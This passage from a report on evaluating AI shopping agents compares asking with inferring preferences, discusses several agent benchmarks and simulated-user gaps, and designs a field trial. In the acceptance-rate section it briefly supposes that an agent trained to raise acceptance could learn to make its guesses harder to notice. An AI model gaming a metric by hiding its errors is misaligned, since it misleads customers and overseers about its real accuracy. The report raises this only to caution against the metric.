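| Always infer | 0 | 25 | $375 | $50 |
| Always ask | 100 | 5 | $175 | $110 |
| Ask in all 40 unclear cases | 40 | 5 | $115 | $50 |
| Ask in only 20 of the unclear cases | 20 | 15 | $245 | $50 |

Asking every time costs $60 more than asking only in unclear cases, but both policies produce 95 correct orders, so comparing their success rates wouldn't show the difference. The 60 extra questions prevent no errors on average, because in clear cases the runner's answers are wrong as often as inferences from the history.

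The $115 result depends on the agent correctly identifying the unclear cases. An overconfident agent that treats all 100 cases as clear never asks, and its loss returns to $375. Each unclear case an agent overlooks adds $6.50 to the loss on average, while each needless question adds only $1. The recall and precision scores in iPrefBench measure these two mistakes separately, but not how much more one matters than the other.

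If an error costs only $2, as a wrong colour might, always inferring ($50) beats always asking ($110), and asking only in the unclear cases breaks even with always inferring. If an error costs less than $2, always inferring is the best of these policies.

The same score can cover an agent that shows its guesses. With the earlier costs of $0.25 to read a guess and $1 to correct it, and with 5% of corrections wrong, showing all 100 guesses would lose $102 if runners caught 90% of the wrong sizes and $234 if they caught half. Showing every guess would beat selective asking only if runners caught at least 86%. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 38% of people described the planted error without first answering questions. At that rate the loss would be $274, though a wrong shoe size is probably easier to spot than an error in a longer recommendation.

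Privacy exposure should be reported separately from the dollar total. A disclosed pregnancy can harm someone long after the purchase, and a single total would let a company offset that harm with a few saved returns. A tester can report which records the agent read, which sensitive conclusions it stored and who received them. In the example, always inferring and selective asking both require the order history for all 100 purchases. Always asking requires no order history, but the agent may store 100 answers. Exposure can also differ between agents with the same dollar total. Two selective agents could both lose $115, even if one read only shoe orders and the other also read pharmacy orders. The user or company could set a limit on exposure and then choose the cheapest policy within it.

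### Ask2Decide and the value of a missing fact

The 100 orders involve only one thing to ask about. Ask2Decide, a test Tang and colleagues published in November 2026, has agents choose among many possible questions. A program computes how much each missing fact could change the best decision. The 43 tasks include scheduling nurses, routing deliveries and planning shared rides. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records. An *operator*, played by a person or a language model, knows the missing facts but answers only questions about a specific object, so asking "Any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

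A plan's loss runs from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that nobody could carry out. In between, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one. The researchers then define the *regret* of not knowing a fact:

regret = the minimum over all plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

Regret here is the worst loss the agent can still suffer after choosing the safest plan. For example, an agent is buying $120 shoes for a runner and doesn't know whether the runner has a race on Sunday. Express delivery adds $8. With standard delivery, the loss is 1 if there is a race, because the shoes arrive too late. With express delivery, there is no loss if there is a race, and a loss of 8/120, or about 0.07, if there isn't. Express delivery is therefore the safest plan, with a regret of only 0.07. If it weren't available, the agent could not protect the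 runner for $8, and a question would be more valuable.

Many facts that matter have a *twin*, a similar-sounding fact that doesn't matter. In one task, it matters that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, but not that vehicle 2 must return by 10:40. An agent that asks indiscriminately can be expected to learn both kinds of fact equally often.

The researchers scored the agent's first plan, then let it revise a rejected plan up to twice. They also gave each model all the facts at the start, to check whether it could solve the problem at all.

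| Model | Questions per task | First plans nobody could carry out | Loss of first plan | Loss after revisions | Loss when told everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

Missing information did more damage than poor planning for all four models. GLM-5.3 Flash learned almost none of the missing facts, but asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On the 17 large tasks where the program could compute every regret exactly, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

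Revisions made the models look more alike. GLM-5.3 Flash improved from 0.98 to 0.62 while asking hardly any questions, because each rejection showed that something was wrong. A test of shopping agents should likewise score the first order, since a runner who has to return the shoes has already been harmed by the mistake.

Ask2Decide has limits as a guide to shopping. Regret measures only the worst case, so a very unlikely race counts as much as an almost certain one. A user's history is useful largely because it shows how likely each possibility is, and the tasks contain no such history. The facts concern matters such as broken trucks and new rules, not personal tastes. The 19 human operators read the facts from notes, so they had little reason to misremember them. Each model attempted each task once in the main test. The researchers counted questions but didn't penalize them, so GPT-6.1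 Sol's lower loss doesn't reflect the extra effort it required from the operator.

### What four other tests leave out

No existing test among these combines a user's history, necessary questions and a realistic price for both kinds of mistake. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowU-Bench*, come close. Their agents operate an emulated Android phone, can read logs of the user's behaviour and may ask the user questions. The user's written profile stays hidden. One of the scores, *interaction efficiency*, is the average of:

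task score / max(number of questions, 1)

The first question therefore doesn't lower the score, but the second halves it. An agent that completes a task perfectly after two questions gets 0.5, the same as an agent that asks nothing and does half the task. If an error costs $15 and a question costs $1, completing the task after two questions would usually be much better.

| Test | What it can measure | What it can't measure |
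|---|---|---|
| VitaBench 2.0 | Whether agents keep up with changing preferences, and whether they look for missing information | What questions cost, or whether users are satisfied |
| KnowU-Bench | Inference from logs, use of questions, and whether agents stop after a refusal | The cost of a first question, or results beyond four invented users |
| Persona2Web | Whether agents find and use preferences in a history while browsing real websites | When to ask, because an agent that stops to ask fails the task |
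| AppWorld-UL | Whether agents ask necessary questions, request approval and report impossible requests | Inference of missing preferences from history, or the cost of unnecessary questions |

The scoring rules can change which policy looks best. In AppWorld-UL, an agent passes only if it completes the task and asks for all the information the researchers removed, so a lucky guess doesn't count. But Chen, Trivedi and colleagues don't penalize extra questions in the main score, because a sensible question might be missing from their list. They report precision separately, which shows how many of the agent's questions fell outside the list.

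In VitaBench 2.0, Claude models averaged 46.0 out of 100 on ordinary personalized tasks and 27.4 on those with missing information. The agent could sometimes find that information by searching and sometimes had to ask, so the lower score doesn't show whether it failed to search or failed to ask. GPT-4.1 both played the user and judged the results, so its habits could affect both the user's replies and the scores.

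On KnowU-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 44% of personalized tasks while asking an average of 0.4 questions per task. Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many questions but succeeded less often. Still, KnowU-Bench attributes two thirds of Claude's failures on these tasks to insufficient clarification, so Claude would probably have done better with a few more well-chosen questions.

Persona2Web uses real websites, which is more realistic but makes results harder to repeat. GPT-4.1's success rate was 11 percentage points lower in a retest three months later, although the agents found and used the right preferences about as well as before. Success rates from different months may therefore not be comparable.

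Researchers could compare the policies directly by writing pairs of shopping requests in which the user's history determines a detail in one request but not in the other. They could then give each agent the same catalogue and deduct points for every question it asks and every detail it gets wrong, with a penalty set for each detail. A person or model would have to answer the questions.

### Whether simulated users behave like people

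Simulated users make it easy to repeat a test thousands of times, but they may be too helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people contact the same customer service agent about 165 airline and retail problems. They compared the people with 31 language models playing the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users.

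The models gave fuller answers than people did. GPT-4o wrote short messages 1% of the time, compared with 29% for people. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, included almost twice as many details such as order numbers in each message. The models also seemed more patient. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49% of its messages, against 15% for people, and simulated users often tried another approach where a person would complain. Tang and colleagues saw a similar difference in Ask2Decide. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator.

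Such helpfulness favours policies that ask. In the 100 shoe orders, the result depends heavily on how often answers are wrong:

| Wrong answers | Always infer | Always ask | Ask only in unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $375 | $100 | $85 |
| 5% | $375 | $175 | $115 |
| 20% | $375 | $400 | $205 |

Always asking would look much better than always inferring in a test with a simulated user who never makes a mistake, but it would be worse if real shoppers gave wrong answers 20% of the time. Selective asking would still perform best in this example.

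Results also vary with the model that plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the same retail agent and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A difference of that size between two asking policies could therefore come from the choice of simulated user.

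The simulated customer represented some people better than others. In the same study, agents succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Their results with the simulated customer were closer to those with the Standard American English speakers, so a policy could do well in simulation but still serve some groups badly.

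Simulations don't always make tasks look easier. On tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 31% of US participants. Part of this difference is probably due to chance, because the researchers selected those tasks for their simulated failures. On tasks the agent had passed in three of the five runs, it succeeded with only 39% of participants.

Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62% of failed conversations with people to the user alone, compared with 40% of those with simulated users. But the people were playing invented customers from written instructions. A participant might overlook a customer's shoe size even though they would remember their own, so these experiments may exaggerate how often real shoppers answer incorrectly.

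Another problem is that automatic scores often disagree with people's judgments. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged that a third of the conversations the program had marked as successful were failures or only partial successes, and that 71% of those it had marked as failures were successful. A shop therefore can't assume that an agent that passes an automatic test will satisfy its customers.

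Making simulated users more realistic is possible but difficult. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed, its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Tang and colleagues had more success with a simulated operator that copies how often real operators reject a plan, give a hint or answer briefly. Its replies were about half as far from people's as those of the ordinary simulated operator. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulations for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the ranking of the agents changes, the simulation isn't good enough to support the conclusion.

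### A field trial with real shoppers

A shop could learn more by randomly assigning consenting customers to different policies. One group's agent would infer every detail. Another would ask about every open detail, a third would ask only when the expected harm from a wrong guess exceeded the burden of asking, and a fourth would show its guesses and wait for approval. Within each group, half the agents could use only orders in the same category and half a wider history, to show how much accuracy improves when agents see more of a customer's data. All the agents should run on the same model and search the same catalogue.

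The shop should assign policies by account, not by order. If a customer answers a question about size on Monday, the agent can use that answer for Friday's order, so switching policies between the two orders would mix the policies' effects. The trial should last several months to cover repeat purchases and their return periods.

| Outcome | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Returns, with reasons | Wrong details that customers noticed after delivery |
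| Corrections before payment | Wrong guesses that customers caught in time |
| Abandoned orders | Customers who gave up, perhaps because of too many questions |
| Time spent | Effort spent answering, checking and returning items, with waiting time counted separately |
| Later opt-outs | Annoyance or privacy concerns that one order may not reveal |
| Results for people with unusual tastes | Harm that the average could hide |

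The shop should compare all the customers it assigned to each policy, including those who bought nothing. Otherwise, an agent that asks ten questions may look very accurate because only the most patient customers finish their orders.

The shop should also decide before the trial who counts as having unusual tastes, for example people who need rare shoe widths. In the model by Park and colleagues, a policy can have the best average result while consistently failing a minority. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a fall in returns from 10% to 8% takes about 3,300 customers per policy if each places one order. If a tenth of customers have unusual tastes, detecting the same fall among them takes about 33,000 customers per policy, unless the shop recruits more of them. Zalando's trials had hundreds of thousands of customers in each group, so this is feasible for a large retailer.

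Acceptance is a tempting measure because the shop can record it instantly, but it can be highest when people check least. If p is the chance that a guess is right and d the chance that the user notices and changes a wrong one, and nobody changes a correct guess, then:

acceptance rate = 1 − (1 − p) × d

If an agent's guesses are right 75% of the time, customers who catch 90% of the errors accept 77.5% of the guesses, while customers who catch only 10% accept 97.5%. A shop that judged its agent by acceptance would therefore prefer whichever display people check less carefully, although the guesses are no better. An agent trained to raise acceptance could learn to make its guesses harder to notice. Returns are a useful check, but they don't reveal when customers keep shoes that pinch.

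The shop could measure accuracy more directly by asking a random sample of customers for their size before showing them the agent's guess. Comparing the two would show whether the agent predicted what the customer would have said. A few weeks later, the shop could ask whether the shoes fitted and whether the customer would choose them again, to find out whether the choice was a good one.

The shop could measure d separately by planting known errors in practice orders, where nobody pays or receives anything. Zheng and colleagues show how to keep such a test fair. For each part of a decision, they wrote four versions of the recommendation, pairing each of the user's two possible preferences with either a correct or a faulty detail, so the assistant could follow whatever the user answered and still include a planned error. For shoes, the practice order could show the runner's chosen colour in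 either the right size or the wrong one. The shop should then compare the practice results with the corrections and returns from actual orders, where customers spend their own money.
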